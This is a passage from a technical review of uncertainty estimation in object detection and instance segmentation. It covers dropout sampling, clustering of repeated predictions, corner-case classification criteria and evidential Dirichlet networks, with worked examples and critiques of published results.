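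Another choice is how many passes must find an object before it counts. *LiDAR-MIMO* (2022) groups detections from several output heads of one laser-based network into clusters, and keeps a cluster only if more than half of the possible outputs support it. Such a rule removes many false detections, but it would also remove a half-hidden pedestrian found in 40 of 100 passes. Keeping rare detections, however, can let in more false ones. When Heidecker and colleagues went from 10 to 100 passes on COCO, the number of missed objects fell from 6,441 to 5,926, but detections that matched no real object rose from 37,675 to 42,935, and the computation took ten times as long.

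### Gaussian mixtures

The Kassel group treats each box as a point in four dimensions, one for each coordinate. Repeated predictions of one object form a cloud of points, and a Gaussian mixture describes all the clouds at once:

$$p(b) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(b \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of cloud $k$, $\Sigma_k$ describes its size and shape, and $\pi_k$ is its share of the boxes. The usual fitting procedure starts from a guess, calculates how likely each box is to belong to each cloud, uses those probabilities to update the clouds, and repeats until little changes. Because each cloud has its own shape, the mixture can fit both a truck whose right edge varies by 30 pixels and a car next to it whose edges hardly move, whereas a single IoU threshold applies the same overlap requirement to both.

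The 2021 system used an ordinary Gaussian mixture, which requires setting the number of clouds, $K$, in advance. But the number of objects in the image is unknown, and a single pass can't reliably supply it because it may miss some objects or detect objects that aren't there. Setting $K$ one too low can put the two pedestrians in the same cloud, and setting it too high can split a truck into two clouds.

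The 2023 system replaced this with a Bayesian Gaussian mixture. The user sets only an upper limit on the number of clouds, and a prior over the shares $\pi_k$ favours using few of them. During fitting, the shares of unneeded clouds shrink towards zero. The Bayesian mixture did better on COCO than agglomerative clustering, which starts with every box as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The 2024 system also uses the Bayesian mixture.

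It can still merge the two pedestrians' boxes into one cluster. With edges that vary by 2 pixels and a gap of 20, the two clouds are clearly separate, but if the edges varied by 15 pixels, the clouds would overlap so much that one broad cloud would describe the boxes almost as well as two, and the prior would favour one. Matching is therefore least reliable where the network is most uncertain, which is where corner cases are expected. An easily checked warning sign is a cluster with many more boxes than there were passes, which probably contains more than one object.

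### Matching masks in Mask2Former

Box clustering suits Mask2Former less well, because the network predicts masks directly. Every pass returns the same number of candidate objects, but candidate 4 in one pass may correspond to candidate 21 in the next. Smith and Ferrie match them with a method they call Mask Distance. For each candidate mask $M_a$ from the earlier passes, it selects the new mask $M_p$ that differs least, pixel by pixel:

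$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p} \lVert \sigma(M_p) - \sigma(M_a) \rVert$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the raw mask values into probabilities between 0 and 1, and the double bars denote the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). The method ignores classes, so a candidate can change from "truck" to "bus" without losing its match.

After the first two passes, the program compares each new pass with a running average of the earlier ones. This reduces the influence of any one poor pass and keeps memory use from growing with the number of passes. Smith and Ferrie could combine 20 predictions on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. In their tests on Cityscapes, Mask Distance gave better segmentation and more useful uncertainty estimates than a sequential method or averaging inside the network. They tested semantic and panoptic segmentation, in which each pixel gets one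 label, so the advantage may differ for instance segmentation.

Small objects could be matched incorrectly. Suppose a distant pedestrian's mask covers 50 pixels, and the mask from the next pass is the same size but shifted, so that the two share only 20 pixels. The masks differ in 60 pixels, which gives a distance of 7.7. An empty mask differs from the first in only 50 pixels, a distance of 7.1, so an unused candidate with a nearly empty mask would be the closer match.

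### The cost in accuracy

Dropout removes part of the network in every pass, which may make its predictions worse. In the Kassel group's 2023 tests on COCO, the original Mask R-CNN reached an mAP of 51.7% for boxes and 48.8% for masks. With a dropout rate of 0.2 and focal loss, the figures were 50.1% and 48.0%, and they were lower still at a rate of 0.5.

Focal loss gives less weight during training to examples the network already gets right. It multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the score of the correct class. With $\gamma = 2$, an example scored 0.9 counts for a hundredth of its usual loss, and one scored 0.5 for a quarter. The group also tried temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence of the scores after training. Because the better dropout network differs from the original in both dropout and focal loss, its drop in mAP of 1.6 points for boxes and 0.8 for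 masks cannot be attributed to dropout alone. The drop is small, and a dropout rate of 0.2 seems a reasonable compromise, though mAP does not show whether the spread of predictions at that rate is the most informative.

### Empty masks

The 2023 system sometimes returns a box and a class for an object but an empty mask. An error in the class head could cause this. If a pass labels a trailer "bus", the network uses the mask it predicted for the bus class, which may have no pixel above the 0.5 cut-off. Dropout in the mask head could also empty the mask of a faint object. If the object's pixels normally have probabilities around 0.55, switching off a few units that they all depend on may push them all below 0.5. A badly shifted box might also contain too little of the object for the mask head to detect.

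Empty masks shrink the average outline. In the 2024 system, a pixel belongs to the average mask if more than half of the masks in the cluster include it. Suppose 30 of 100 masks are empty, and 45 of the other 70 include a certain pixel at the edge of a truck. That pixel would be part of the average if only the 70 counted, but it is left out because 45 is less than half of 100. Deleting the empty masks restores the outline but also removes a sign that the object was difficult for the network to segment, so it would make sense to record the number of empty masks separately.

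## How do repeated predictions become a verdict, and how often is it right?

After clustering, each detected object has up to about 100 class scores, boxes and masks, but users need one judgement about whether to trust the detection. To make this judgement, Heidecker and colleagues (2024) reduce each cluster to a set of numbers, the corner-case criteria, which a classifier then uses to put the detection into one of five categories.

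### The five categories

A detection's true category depends on whether its class is right and on its IoU with the real object:

- True positive: the class is right and the IoU is above 0.5.
- Localization corner case: the class is right, but the IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5.
- Classification corner case: the class is wrong, but the IoU is above 0.5.
- Combined corner case: the class is wrong and the IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5.
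- False positive: the IoU is below 0.1, or there is no real object to match. A second detection of the same object also goes here.

Suppose again that a truck's true box is 100 pixels wide. If the predicted box is the right size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 0.67, and the detection is a true positive if labeled "truck" and a classification corner case if labeled "bus". At 40 pixels, the IoU is 0.43, and the detection is a localization corner case if labeled "truck" and a combined corner case if labeled "bus". The detection is still a corner case at 80 pixels, where the IoU is 0.11, but it is a false positive at 85 pixels, where the IoU is 0.08.

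Missed objects would form a sixth category, but they produce no cluster to classify. Heidecker and colleagues say that the upper threshold of 0.5 can be chosen freely and may be too low in future. They chose it because detections below 0.5 don't count as correct in standard accuracy scores, so they expect the network to gain most from learning those objects.

The category seems to depend on how well the boxes overlap, not the masks. The paper's supplement lists one example with a box IoU of 0.75 and a mask IoU of 0.49 as a classification corner case, although its mask IoU would make it a combined one. A detection with a good box but a poor mask, such as one that leaves out half of a truck's trailer, can therefore count as a true positive, which is a strange gap in a method for instance segmentation.

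### Criteria for the class

Suppose a cluster contains $N$ predictions, and $c_j^k$ is the score that prediction $j$ gives to class $k$. The program calculates the mean and standard deviation for each class:

$$\bar{c}^{\,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j^k, \qquad \sigma_{c^k} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(c_j^k - \bar{c}^{\,k}\right)^2}$$

The method uses four criteria: the mean and standard deviation of the score for the class with the highest mean, and the same two values for the runner-up. For the vehicle that three passes labelled "truck", "truck" and "bus", the mean scores are 0.52 for "truck" and 0.38 for "bus", and both standard deviations are 0.10. The means are close enough, given this variation, for "bus" to outscore "truck" in some passes, as it did in the third.

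### Criteria for the box

For the box, the program calculates the standard deviation of each edge and divides it by the size of the average box. For the right edge $x_2$ and the average width $\bar{w}$, the criterion is

$$\frac{\sigma_{x_2}}{\bar{w}} = \frac{1}{\bar{w}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(x_{2,j} - \bar{x}_2\right)^2}$$

Suppose five passes predict the right edge of a car at pixels 170, 198, 200, 202 and 230, and the average box is 100 pixels wide. The mean is 200 and the squared deviations add up to 1,808. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a spread of 21.3 pixels, and dividing that by the box width gives a normalized spread of about 0.21. If the edges were at 199, 200, 200, 200 and 201, the spread would be 0.7 pixels, or 0.007 when normalized. Both sets have the same mean, so the average box would not distinguish them.

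Dividing the spread by the object's size makes near and far objects comparable. A spread of 20 pixels is minor for a bus 400 pixels wide (0.05), but it is half the width of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide (0.5).

The program calculates the same kind of spread for the box's centre, width and height. These spreads can differ from those of the edges. For example, when a box slides from side to side without changing size, its centre and its left and right edges vary but its width does not.

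Two further criteria use overlap. The program calculates the IoU between each predicted box $b_j$ and the average box $\bar{b}$, then takes the mean and the standard deviation of the results:

$$\overline{iou}_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{IoU}(b_j, \bar{b})$$

If only the right edge moves, the five IoUs in the first set above are 0.70, 0.98, 1, 0.98 and 0.77, with a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The second set has a mean of 0.996.

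### Criteria for the mask

The program also draws the tightest box around each mask and measures how much the box's centre, width and height vary. It then calculates the IoU of each mask with the average mask, and again keeps the mean and standard deviation.

The last mask criterion is the standard deviation of the mask areas divided by their mean, $\sigma_{A}/\bar{A}$, where the area $A_j$ is the number of pixels in mask $j$. Suppose 50 of 100 masks cover only a truck's cab and front half, 6,000 pixels, and the other 50 cover the whole vehicle, 10,000 pixels. The mean is 8,000 pixels and the standard deviation is 2,000, so the normalized spread is 0.25. This criterion doesn't capture differences in position. Masks of equal size in different places have zero spread, but their IoUs with the average mask would be low.

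### Criteria that compare the box with the mask

Mask R-CNN predicts the box and the mask with separate heads, and Heidecker and colleagues assume that the two should match in a well-trained network. Their simplest test is the IoU between the average box and the box around the average mask. A high value means that both heads place the object in nearly the same location.

The other four criteria in this group compare how consistent the two heads are. Each pass gives one IoU between its box and the average box, and another between its mask and the average mask. The program smooths each set of IoUs into a curve, $p_b$ for boxes and $p_m$ for masks, and measures the difference between the curves. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

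$$\text{KL}(p_b \,|\, p_m) = \int p_b(t)\,\log\frac{p_b(t)}{p_m(t)}\,dt$$

It is zero when the curves are identical and large when boxes often have an IoU that masks almost never have. Swapping the curves gives a different result, so the program uses both directions. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this asymmetry by comparing each curve with their average $m = (p_b + p_m)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(p_b, p_m) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(p_b\,|\,m) + \text{KL}(p_m\,|\,m)}{2}}$$

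The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one curve into the other. IoU runs from 0 to 1, so this distance should hardly exceed 1, but the supplement lists a value of 1.97. The program may have measured distances between the heights of the curves instead of between IoUs, in which case the criterion is not the distance it is named after.

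The two heads can have equal IoU distributions without making identical predictions, although the paper claims otherwise. If the boxes have IoUs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 over four passes, and the masks have 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the distributions are the same even though one head has a much lower IoU than the other in each pass. Comparing the two IoUs pass by pass would show this.

### Six detections from the supplement

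The groups together contain 26 numbers per object. The supplement lists these numbers for seven detections from NuImages, and the table shows a selection of them for six of those detections. Only the table's first two columns require labels.

| True category | Box IoU with real object | Top class score: mean (spread) | Mean IoU with average box | IoU of average box and mask's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
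| True positive | 0.80 | 0.85 (0.07) | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Localization corner case | 0.38 | 0.69 (0.11) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Classification corner case | 0.75 | 0.76 (0.29) | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Combined corner case | 0.34 | 0.50 (0.32) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| False positive | 0 | 0.56 (0.05) | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| False positive | 0 | 0.52 (0.17) | 0.46 | 0.36 |

The combined corner case has the most consistent boxes of the six, with a mean IoU of 0.90, but their average overlaps poorly with the real object. The network put the box in nearly the same wrong place each time. Its class scores varied a lot, so a classifier that used them might still have detected the error.

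The first false positive has the steadiest class score in the table, steadier even than the true positive's. It stands out because its box and mask are in largely different places. The second false positive has boxes that vary widely. Only the mean top class score ranks the true positive above all the errors, but it does not separate corner cases from false positives, because two of the corner cases score higher than both false positives and the third scores lower. No single criterion in the table separates all three groups, which is a reason to combine them.

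### How much one criterion tells

Heidecker and colleagues also measured how closely each box and mask criterion follows the true IoU. They used the Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line describes the relationship, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. Both range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

The spread of the box edges correlated only very weakly with the box's true IoU. With 10 passes, the Pearson correlation was about −0.1 on COCO and between −0.12 and −0.15 on NuImages. The negative sign is expected, since boxes whose edges vary more tend to be worse. The mean IoU with the average box had a slightly stronger correlation (0.16 on COCO and 0.23 on NuImages), and the agreement between box and mask had a stronger one still (0.25 and 0.38). The strongest Pearson correlation overall was 0.58, between the box-mask agreement and the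 mask's true IoU on NuImages without dropout, but even this means that a straight line accounts for only about a third of the variation.

Two rows of the supplement are probably mislabelled in some columns. With 100 passes, masks that agree with their average tend to be more accurate, as expected, with a Pearson correlation of 0.29 on COCO. With 10 passes, the correlation is −0.15, which would mean that consistent masks are less accurate. The correlation for the standard deviation of the mask IoUs also changes sign between 100 and 10 passes, but in the opposite direction, and both rows show the same pattern on NuImages. Swapping the two rows in the affected columns would make all the results consistent.

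The network's ordinary confidence score can be a stronger indicator than any of these. In *Improving Video Instance Segmentation by Light-weight Temporal Uncertainty Estimates*, Maag, Hüger and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of 0.73 between Mask R-CNN's score and the true IoU on KITTI, a set of street videos from Karlsruhe. This figure is not directly comparable with the others because the task was easier. The network only had to find cars and pedestrians, and it reached an mAP of almost 90%. The 2024 supplement gives no correlation for the class scores.

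The paper plots the average and variation of detections' top scores for NuImages. Detections with the right class mostly averaged above about 0.67, while those with the wrong class were mostly below it. Among detections with the right class, scores varied more as the boxes got worse. Heidecker and colleagues suggest that a threshold at about 0.67 could separate right from wrong classes. However, false positives, the largest group of errors, had an average top score of almost exactly 0.67, so the threshold would fall in the middle of that group.

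They then trained decision trees on different selections of criteria to find the most useful ones. One search started with no criteria and added the most helpful one at each step, while the other started with all of them and removed the least useful. Each produced a list of ten, but only four criteria appeared on both: the spread of the top class score, the mean and spread of the runner-up's score, and the mean IoU with the average box. This small overlap suggests that many of the criteria are probably interchangeable. Neither list included the mean of the top score, perhaps because the runner-up's score already contains much of the same information. The final classifiers used all the criteria, since every smaller selection did worse.

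### The experiment

Heidecker and colleagues tested on the official validation images from COCO (4,952 images with 36,335 labelled objects) and NuImages (14,884 images with 136,074). They set aside a random tenth of the training images for the classifiers and trained Mask R-CNN on the rest. The network had a dropout rate of 0.2 and processed each test image either 10 or 100 times. For comparison, they ran the ordinary Mask R-CNN once per image, without non-maximum suppression.

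The category counts for COCO were:

| True category | One pass, no dropout | 10 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 16,040 (46.1%) | 23,778 (35.2%) | 24,554 (33.5%) |
| Localization corner case | 3,378 (9.7%) | 3,213 (4.8%) | 2,901 (4.0%) |
| Classification corner case | 1,275 (3.7%) | 1,714 (2.5%) | 1,749 (2.4%) |
| Combined corner case | 1,077 (3.1%) | 1,189 (1.8%) | 1,205 (1.6%) |
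| False positive | 13,057 (37.5%) | 37,675 (55.8%) | 42,935 (58.5%) |
| All detections | 34,827 | 67,569 | 73,344 |

With 10 passes, the three kinds of corner case total 6,116, or about 9% of detections. On NuImages, they total 17,223, or 9.5%. False positives are less common on NuImages, at 34.9% of detections, and true positives make up 55.6%.

More passes reduced the number of localization corner cases, especially on NuImages, where it fell from 9,800 to 7,546, probably because averaging more boxes gives a better box. The number of classification corner cases hardly changed, so extra passes seem to do little to correct a wrong class. The paper assumes that mostly the same objects are corner cases at 10 and at 100 passes but does not check this.

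Heidecker and colleagues then trained five standard classifiers to predict the category from the criteria: a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine, a Gaussian process classifier and a small neural network with one hidden layer. They used default settings for everything except the size of the neural network. Because the categories differ so much in size, they randomly discarded examples of the common ones before training. Otherwise, a classifier could do well on average by almost never predicting a corner case.

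### How often the verdict was right

The paper reports a class-weighted F1 score for each classifier. For a single category, F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a classifier calls 100 detections localization corner cases and is right about 40 of them, out of 80 that exist, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.44. A class-weighted score normally averages the F1 scores of all the categories in proportion to their size. The scores printed for COCO were:

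| Classifier | One pass, no dropout | 10 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Decision tree | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The Gaussian process did best, with a plain decision tree close behind. Heidecker and colleagues conclude that the criteria can identify the categories "to some extent", which seems about right. With 10 passes, the best classifier recognised 70% of true positives, 45% of localization corner cases, 39% of classification corner cases, 37% of combined ones and 38% of false positives. Random guessing among the five categories would get 20% of each, so the criteria clearly contain information, but the classifier still put more than half the corner cases in the wrong category.

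The weighted score is a weak measure of corner-case detection. If the weights follow the COCO counts, true and false positives make up 91% of the score at 10 passes. A program that called every detection a false positive would get 0.40 at 10 passes and 0.43 at 100 without finding any corner cases. The Gaussian process got 0.50 and 0.45, respectively. A separate F1 score for each kind of corner case would have been more informative.

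The paper also reports F1 scores for NuImages, and they are almost identical to those for COCO. Of the 15 pairs of scores, 14 agree to two decimal places, and the support vector machine's pair differs only slightly, at 0.43 and 0.42. The datasets differ in their images, classes and share of false positives, so independent experiments would be unlikely to agree this closely. One set may have been copied by mistake, or the classifiers may have processed both datasets together. Until someone explains the match, the two sets are best treated as one result, not as evidence that the classifier works equally well on driving scenes.

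### Why more passes did worse

The system with no dropout had the highest F1 score, and going from 10 to 100 passes lowered the score further. This seems odd, because more passes should give a better estimate of the spread. Apparently they did, as the Spearman correlation between a box's true IoU and its mean IoU with the average box rose from 0.18 to 0.33 on COCO and from 0.35 to 0.50 on NuImages.

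The set of detections to classify got worse with more passes. A single pass with no dropout produced 13,057 false positives on COCO. Ten dropout passes produced 24,618 more, along with 7,738 more true positives, or about three false positives for each true positive. Going from 10 to 100 passes added 5,260 false positives and only 776 true positives, or almost seven for each. Each pass gives the network another chance to mistake background for an object. Heidecker and colleagues suspect that these detections of nonexistent objects lower the scores.

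A change in the mix of categories can change overall accuracy even if the classifier stays equally good at each one. Applying the five recognition rates above to the COCO counts gives an overall accuracy of 53% for the mix without dropout, 50% for the mix at 10 passes and 49% for the mix at 100. The change in the mix therefore explains some of the decline in F1, but probably not all of it.

Small clusters may explain part of the rest. If the network mistakes a patch of road for a dog in two out of 100 passes, the resulting cluster has only two boxes. These can be close together by chance, which makes the object look certain. With only one box, the formula for the standard deviation divides by zero. The 26 criteria don't include the number of predictions in the cluster or the share of passes that detected the object. Either would be easy to add and could help identify such clusters.

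The comparison between the systems is also uneven. Without dropout, the network missed about 40% of the labelled objects on COCO, against 18% with dropout and 10 passes, and its box mAP was 0.374 instead of 0.488. The objects it found were probably the easier ones, which may have made classification easier. Its F1 of 0.58 therefore doesn't show that it would work better in a car.

Dropout is supposed to reveal epistemic uncertainty, but there is much less reason to think that overlapping boxes from a single pass do. If classification based on those boxes is at least as good as classification based on dropout, the classifier may not depend much on epistemic uncertainty. Testing this would require applying the dropout-based and single-pass criteria to the same detections.

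### Sampling helps when the detections stay fixed

In the University of Wuppertal group's method from *MetaDetect* (2020), the network first makes a prediction without dropout. Dropout is then switched on, and the program records how the output changes at each detection's anchor, the position and shape from which the network predicted the box. This adds 20 numbers to the description of each detection but cannot add new detections. It also avoids the clustering problem, because outputs from the same anchor belong together.

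In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021) tested dropout on the boxes left after duplicates were removed. They ran 30 dropout passes per image and used a classifier to decide only whether each box was a true or a false positive. With the YOLOv3 detector on COCO, the network's own score gave an AUROC of 83.8%, and the dropout measurements raised it to 89.6%. On KITTI, dropout raised the AUROC from 96.5% to 97.6%.

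Another measure uses gradients. The program treats a predicted box as the correct answer and calculates how much training on it would change the network's weights. A large change suggests that the prediction is uncertain. Combining this measure with the dropout and MetaDetect measurements gave an AUROC of 91.6% on COCO, so each seems to provide information that the others lack.

Riedlinger and colleagues tested the measures on KITTI images containing 1,152 pedestrians. With at most 50 misses allowed, the ordinary score left about 1,200 false detections, the dropout measurements 600 to 700, and the combination about 450. When misses and false detections counted equally, however, the ordinary score had the fewest errors, around 350. The dropout measurements and the combination were better only when missing a pedestrian was the worse mistake, as it would be on a road.

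These results suggest that dropout is useful for judging detections and that the problems in the 2024 study come largely from using it to create them. But a system that keeps the original list of detections misses a half-hidden pedestrian whom only some of the dropout passes detect.

### Why false positives look like corner cases

According to Heidecker and colleagues, localization and combined corner cases are hard to separate from false positives. One reason is the IoU threshold of 0.1. It assigns the truck boxes that were 80 and 85 pixels out of place to different categories, though the network may be equally uncertain about both.

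Duplicates are another reason. Suppose the clustering splits a truck's predictions into two groups, both labelled "truck", with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.7. The first is a true positive and the second a false positive, although its class is right and its box is good. Each of the 26 numbers describes only one cluster, so none indicates whether a better cluster covers the same truck. Removing duplicates after clustering, or adding the overlap with the nearest other cluster as a criterion, might help. The paper does not report how many false positives are duplicates.

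Some false positives may also be real objects that the labels leave out. COCO has a class for horses but none for deer. If the network labels a deer "horse" and outlines it perfectly, the detection still counts as a false positive because there is no labelled object to match. Under the definitions based on novelty, the deer would be among the most interesting corner cases in the dataset.

The confusion matters because there are so many false positives. With 10 passes on COCO, the classifier would put about 23,400 of the 37,675 false positives in some other category. If only a third of those went into the corner-case categories, there would be about 7,800 false flags, more than the 6,116 actual corner cases. Mistaking a false positive for a corner case may be harmless when choosing images to label, because the network could learn from either error. But a moving car needs to respond differently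 to a badly placed box around a real truck than to a box around nothing.

### Right or wrong in two categories

For instance segmentation, Maag and colleagues asked only whether a detection's IoU is below 0.5. This puts poorly placed boxes and false positives in the same category, so there is no boundary at 0.1.

One method, which did not use dropout, followed each object through a video and recorded changes in its shape, size and position, along with the network's score and the uncertainty of the pixels. If a supposed pedestrian jumps sideways or changes shape between frames, the detection is probably wrong. For Mask R-CNN on KITTI, the best classifier had an AUROC of 98.8% and classified about 95% of detections correctly. Of the 17,211 detections, 6,614 had an IoU below 0.5, so labeling every detection correct would have been right 62% of the time. At a similar number of missed objects,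 the classifier reduced false positives by up to 43% compared with a threshold on the network's score.

This is far better than the 2024 results, but the reasons are hard to separate. There were two possible answers instead of five, the network looked for two classes instead of 17 or 81, and the classifier could use earlier frames. The test may also have been somewhat easy, because Maag and colleagues divided the detections from nine videos at random into training and test parts. Unless they kept whole videos together, nearly identical views of one car, a tenth of a second apart, could be in both parts. Testing on entire videos that were left out of training would be stricter.

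### Where the labels come in

Heidecker and colleagues say their method detects corner cases without relying on ground truth, meaning human labels. This is correct for the criteria, because once the network is trained, the program can calculate the spread of a box edge for any image from the road.

The classifier, by contrast, learned which values of the criteria go with which category from labelled images, where a program had compared every detection with the real objects. The network must not have trained on these images, because networks tend to make fewer mistakes on images they were trained on. The study set aside a tenth of the original training images for this step. Riedlinger and colleagues and Maag and colleagues also trained their classifiers on labelled detections.

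Even a simple threshold has to be checked against labels. A developer could flag every object whose edge spread exceeds 0.2, but would need labelled examples to tell whether 0.2 is a sensible limit and how many errors it catches. The suggested threshold of 0.67 for class scores came from a plot that sorted the detections by their true category. Without labels, a developer can still rank objects by uncertainty and inspect the most uncertain ones, though a ranking based on a single criterion would be rough because the correlations are weak.

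A team therefore needs fewer labels, because it can label a few thousand images, train the classifier on them, and apply it to millions of unlabelled ones. But if the team retrains the network, changes the dropout rate or increases the number of passes, the criteria for the same object will change, and the old boundary between "true positive" and "corner case" may no longer be correct. The team would then have to retrain the classifier, and it could reuse the labelled images only if it had kept them out of the network's training.

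## How can a network estimate its uncertainty in a single pass?

An evidential network can estimate its uncertainty in a single pass by predicting a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, rather than just one set. The width of that distribution measures the uncertainty. This avoids the extra computation that repeated predictions require, and the need to match those predictions to objects.

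### Evidence behind a probability

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pixel belongs to a truck, the usual choice is the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ for yes and $\beta$ for no, which work roughly like counts of observations for and against. Its mean and standard deviation are

$$m = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha+\beta+1}}$$

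Beta(18, 2) and Beta(180, 20) both have a mean of 0.9, the only number a standard network would output. Their parameters add up to 20 and 200, so the second distribution represents ten times as much evidence. Its standard deviation is 0.021, compared with 0.065 for the first.

With $K$ classes, the Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the Beta:

$$\text{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(S)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

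Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The expected probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$, and a common measure of uncertainty is $u = K/S$. Many networks add 1 to each output to get $\alpha_k$, so when the output shows no evidence for any class, every $\alpha_k$ is 1 and $u = 1$.

This lets the network distinguish the two vehicles that a softmax would each score 0.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "bus". Ideally, it would return parameters of 50 and 50 for the familiar vehicle blurred by rain ($u = 0.02$), and 1 and 1 for the clearly visible vehicle of an unknown type ($u = 1$).

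Training is difficult because a label gives the correct class but not the correct amount of evidence, so the network has to learn the amount indirectly. Many versions reward evidence for the right class and add a Kullback–Leibler penalty that pulls the distribution towards a flat one. Developers hope that evidence will then stay low on objects the network has never seen.

### Two numbers per object

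Hammam, Bonarens and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to instance segmentation in *Identifying Out-of-Domain Objects with Dirichlet Deep Neural Networks*. Their backbone feeds three decoders: one predicts a Dirichlet distribution for each pixel, one separates the objects, and one estimates depth. They built a light version on a MobileNet backbone and a heavier one on EfficientNet, with a head derived from Mask R-CNN.

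A variational layer sits between the backbone and the decoders. For each value it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, then passes on $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The noise discourages the decoders from relying on exact values, which should reduce overconfidence.

The training rule treats right and wrong predictions differently. For each pixel, it maximises the logarithm of the Dirichlet density at a target $\theta$:

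$$F(\alpha; \theta) = \log\Gamma(S) - \sum_k \log\Gamma(\alpha_k) + \sum_k (\alpha_k - 1)\log\theta_k$$

The training target gives the true class a probability of 1 if the network's current prediction is right, and gives every class the same probability if the prediction is wrong. Training needs no labelled examples of unfamiliar objects.

After training, the program averages the entropy of the expected class probabilities over each object's mask, and does the same for the Dirichlet strength, $S$. If an object's average strength is below a threshold, the program treats the object as unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD). Above the threshold, the object keeps its class and the average entropy serves as its uncertainty.

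The rule for wrong predictions trains the network to produce high entropy but not low strength. With two classes, the density at equal probabilities rises from 1 for Beta(1, 1) to 3.5 for Beta(10, 10) and 11.3 for Beta(100, 100), so the formula rewards higher strength. Unfamiliar objects tended to have low strength in the experiments, but this does not follow from the formula.

Hammam and colleagues set the threshold to 60% by hand, choosing the value that best separated familiar from unfamiliar objects. Choosing it this way requires examples of both kinds of object, although training does not. If those examples came from the test images, the results would somewhat overstate how well the method works on new images.

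The depth decoder estimates each object's average distance, which the program uses to discard objects too far away to matter. The decoder put 96.5% of correctly detected objects in the right distance range when they were within 7.5 metres, and 79.3% when they were 25 to 37.5 metres away.

With the new outputs, per-object AP on Cityscapes rose from 22.9 to 26.3 for the MobileNet version and from 31.8 to 32.5 for the EfficientNet version. The tests on unfamiliar objects used Lost and Found, a set of real road images with obstacles such as pallets and boxes. The table gives the MobileNet results. An object counts as detected if a predicted mask overlaps it by at least 50%, and as identified if the network also marks it as unfamiliar.

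| Distance | Detected, plain | Detected, Dirichlet | Identified, plain | Identified, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 m | 45.2% | 59.5% | 14.2% | 65.4% |
| Up to 50 m | 34.2% | 43.7% | 16.8% | 56.1% |
| Up to 100 m | 24.9% | 38.3% | 17.5% | 47.1% |

The identification rate can exceed the detection rate, so it is presumably a share of the detected objects. In that case, the Dirichlet network found and flagged about 39% of the obstacles within 25 metres and 18% of those within 100 metres, compared with 6% and 4% for the plain network. This is a large improvement, but most obstacles still went unflagged. Neither rate includes familiar objects wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

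The comparison with other evidential methods is less fair, because Hammam and colleagues judged an earlier type of evidential network by entropy and their own by Dirichlet strength. The earlier network identified only 11.7% of the objects within 25 metres, but it also has a Dirichlet strength, which might have done better. In their own network, strength separated right from wrong predictions better than entropy did on Lost and Found, but worse on Cityscapes. Part of the gap between the networks may therefore come from the choice of measure.

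### Finding uncertain pixels first

In this design, the instance decoder has to outline an obstacle before the program can assess it, but the decoder was trained only on familiar objects. *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* (Gasperini, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2022) presents U3HS, a network that first finds uncertain pixels and then groups them into objects.

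One branch of U3HS predicts a Dirichlet distribution for each pixel. Its loss for a pixel of true class $y$ is

$$L = \psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)$$

where $\psi$, the digamma function, is the derivative of $\log\Gamma$. This is the expected value of $-\log p_y$ over the predicted distribution. Gasperini and colleagues left out the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty because they found it hard to specify a suitable target.

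After training, they calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $u$ over all the training pixels. A new pixel counts as unknown if

$$u \geq \mu + t\sigma$$

with $t = 3$ for networks trained on Cityscapes and $t = 1$ for COCO. If the training pixels averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04, for instance, the Cityscapes threshold would be 0.17.

Another branch gives each pixel an embedding, a list of eight numbers. Training on familiar objects brings together the embeddings of pixels from the same object and moves apart those from different objects. To separate unknown objects, the program applies DBSCAN, a density-clustering method, to the embeddings of the uncertain pixels. It returns isolated pixels to their original class. The program can therefore separate two sheep on a road even if the training data contained no sheep, provided that what the network learned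 about separating individual cars and people also applies to sheep.

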